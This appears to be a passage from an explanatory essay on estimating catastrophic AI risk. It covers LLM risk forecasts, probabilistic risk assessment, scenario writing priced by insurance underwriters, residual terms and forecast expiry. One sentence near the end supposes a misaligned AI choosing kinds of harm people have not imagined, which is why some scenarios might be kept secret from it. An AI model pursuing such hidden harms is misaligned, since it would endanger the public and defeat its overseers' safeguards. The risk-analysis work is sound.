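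Forecasts by AI models agree even more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers, and estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older ones. Models learn from similar text, so their agreement may reflect a shared source instead of independent judgment. Five specialists simulated by a single model are an even weaker check on each other.

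### Writing the assumptions down

A model or forecast can omit a pathway to harm without anyone noticing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to make such omissions easier to find. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's features, including its abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

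A record of assumptions would have been useful in several of the cases above. With the line "the classifiers run on all traffic" in front of them, a reviewer at Anthropic would have known what to check. The record also shows which numbers to recalculate when an assumption fails. But people can only write down the assumptions they notice, and a recorded assumption can still be false. The record also doesn't give P(not D), the chance that the assumed setting fails.

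A list of features is also limited by what it covers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe without giving probabilities. Developers typically test for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but not for gradual loss of control, environmental risk or geopolitical risk. Chin adds that people often neglect second-order effects, such as political instability after AI causes mass unemployment.

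Broad bands avoid false precision, but pathways in the low bands still have to be added up, as do the hazards that reactor analysts screen out. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers and acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety.

### Inventing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that institutions search continually for missing pathways. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes a detailed scenario, which moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organizers publish the result and repeat the process.

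A US government insurance program already does something similar for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of cesium and the wind direction.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson process, events of a given type arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, however long it has been since the last one. Each event causes a random loss Z, with an average of ξ. If N(t) events occur in t years, the total loss is

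X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

and its expected value is λ × ξ × t. Expected losses from different types of event add up, so finding a new type raises the total. Suppose an analyst has considered only failures of the power grid, and a scenario team then adds two more categories (all figures invented):

| Type of event | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1.0 billion |
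| Disruption of ports and air traffic (new) | 0.01 | $30 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Engineered pandemic (new) | 0.001 | $2,000 billion | $2.0 billion |

The expected yearly loss rises from $1.0 billion to $3.3 billion, while the chance of at least one event in a year rises only from 2% to about 3%. The expected loss rises because the first estimate left out more than two-thirds of it, not because the world became more dangerous.

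Carpenter and colleagues write π for the chance that an analyst without a scenario team would have thought of a new category anyway. The expected underestimate for each new category is then (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25% for both categories, the analyst's estimate is still about $1.7 billion too low on average.

### Whether more scenarios inflate the risk

In this example, $2.0 billion of the total depends on a pandemic rate that nobody can check against experience. If the true rate were a tenth of the underwriters' figure, the total would be $1.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that a frightening story could lead people to overestimate its probability, and a regulator might then ban a useful technology. They propose keeping the writers and underwriters separate, so that experienced skeptics can give a vivid but implausible scenario a very low rate. They also say that an imagined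 disaster shouldn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

Separating the writers from the underwriters works only if the underwriters are skeptical. In one case in the paper's model, the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and an analyst who ignores the scenario can do better. The model otherwise assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they all err in the same direction, as the forecasters in the laboratory trial mostly did, repeating the exercise won't remove the error.

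Double counting is a different problem. If a grid failure also closed the ports, an analyst might enter the same losses in both rows. Carpenter and colleagues require categories not to overlap, and they average repeated estimates within a category instead of adding them. They concede that real catastrophes can cascade or arrive in clusters, and say the model could be extended to handle this. If each loss is counted once, correlation doesn't change the average loss but makes very bad years more likely, as with several reactors on one site.

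The total also depends on how the analyst groups scenarios into categories. Suppose the team invents a second pandemic scenario, with the same average loss but a rate of 0.003. The overall total is $5.3 billion if the analyst averages it with the first scenario and $9.3 billion if the analyst treats it as a new category. Averaging is right for two estimates of the same danger, but it gives too low a total for two separate dangers. Whether two scenarios describe the same danger is harder to judge when one is very specific, because a bomb on one street corner is far less likely than a bomb of that kind anywhere.

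Writers can also share blind spots, because they may repeat dramatic stories or concentrate on the subjects they know best. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using diverse teams and auditing how those teams choose scenarios. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Such speculation probably does improve the list of scenarios, but they also warn that it could make analysts overconfident about what is still missing. Because a misaligned AI might choose kinds of harm that people have not imagined, Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems. This secrecy would make it harder for human experts to discuss the scenarios with each other.

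### Choosing a residual figure

Even a good search misses some scenarios, and Carpenter and colleagues don't estimate what is missed. Their stopping rule compares the cost of another round of searching with its expected benefit, so a team may stop before the list is complete.

An analyst could use the results of the search to set a residual term for the dangers it missed. A small residual looks more reasonable if early rounds add billions to the expected loss and the last ten add almost nothing than if every round still turns up something large. This method uses real evidence, but the writers may have run out of ideas while some dangers remained unlisted.

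Any figure chosen by judgment for the residual is partly arbitrary and can easily dominate the total. If the covered pathways have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, a residual of 1 in 100,000 adds little, while a residual of 1 in 1,000 makes up most of the total. Murray and colleagues defend their uncertain estimates by arguing that published numbers let experts see where they disagree. This defense also works for a residual if the analyst reports it separately and explains how they chose it. Anthropic rates its two residual terms but gives no numbers, which makes it harder to see where experts disagree about them.

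It may be easier to work backward from a decision, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. Suppose a regulator will accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000 and the covered pathways are bounded at 4 in 10,000. The developer then has to argue that everything else adds less than 6 in 10,000, and that limit shows how much risk the developer is asking others to take on trust.

### Sensitivity and expiry

Because the SaferAI models multiply their inputs, Murray and colleagues could use logarithms in a sensitivity analysis to divide the increase in risk among those inputs. In the ransomware example above, the higher chance of success accounts for 59% of the increase on the log scale, more attempts for 18%, more groups for 15% and greater damage for 8%. In the real models, no single input was the main driver across the nine scenarios.

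These calculations vary the numbers inside a model but keep its assumptions fixed, so to test a deployment assumption, the analyst has to change it and run the model again. In the example, going from full access for everyone to access for one group in five cut the yearly loss by more than half. That was a larger reduction than from removing AI's influence on the number of attempts, the number of groups and the damage at once. Varying the inputs also can't reveal a scenario that the model doesn't contain.

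The inputs also go out of date. Murray and colleagues say that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, so analysts will have to update their models constantly and eventually retire them. For example, one ransomware group used to steal and encrypt victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. Once an AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, the models produce the same estimate for any stronger AI, so an estimate made with them should expire by then at the latest.

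Having a forecast expire when AI reaches a specified ability can work much better than setting an expiry date. FRI's forecasts were for 2028, but an AI had met one of their main conditions before the study appeared. A rule that reopened the forecast when a model matched the virologists would have taken effect immediately. Such a rule still requires someone to run the test, and outsiders usually can't test a model that its developer keeps for internal use.
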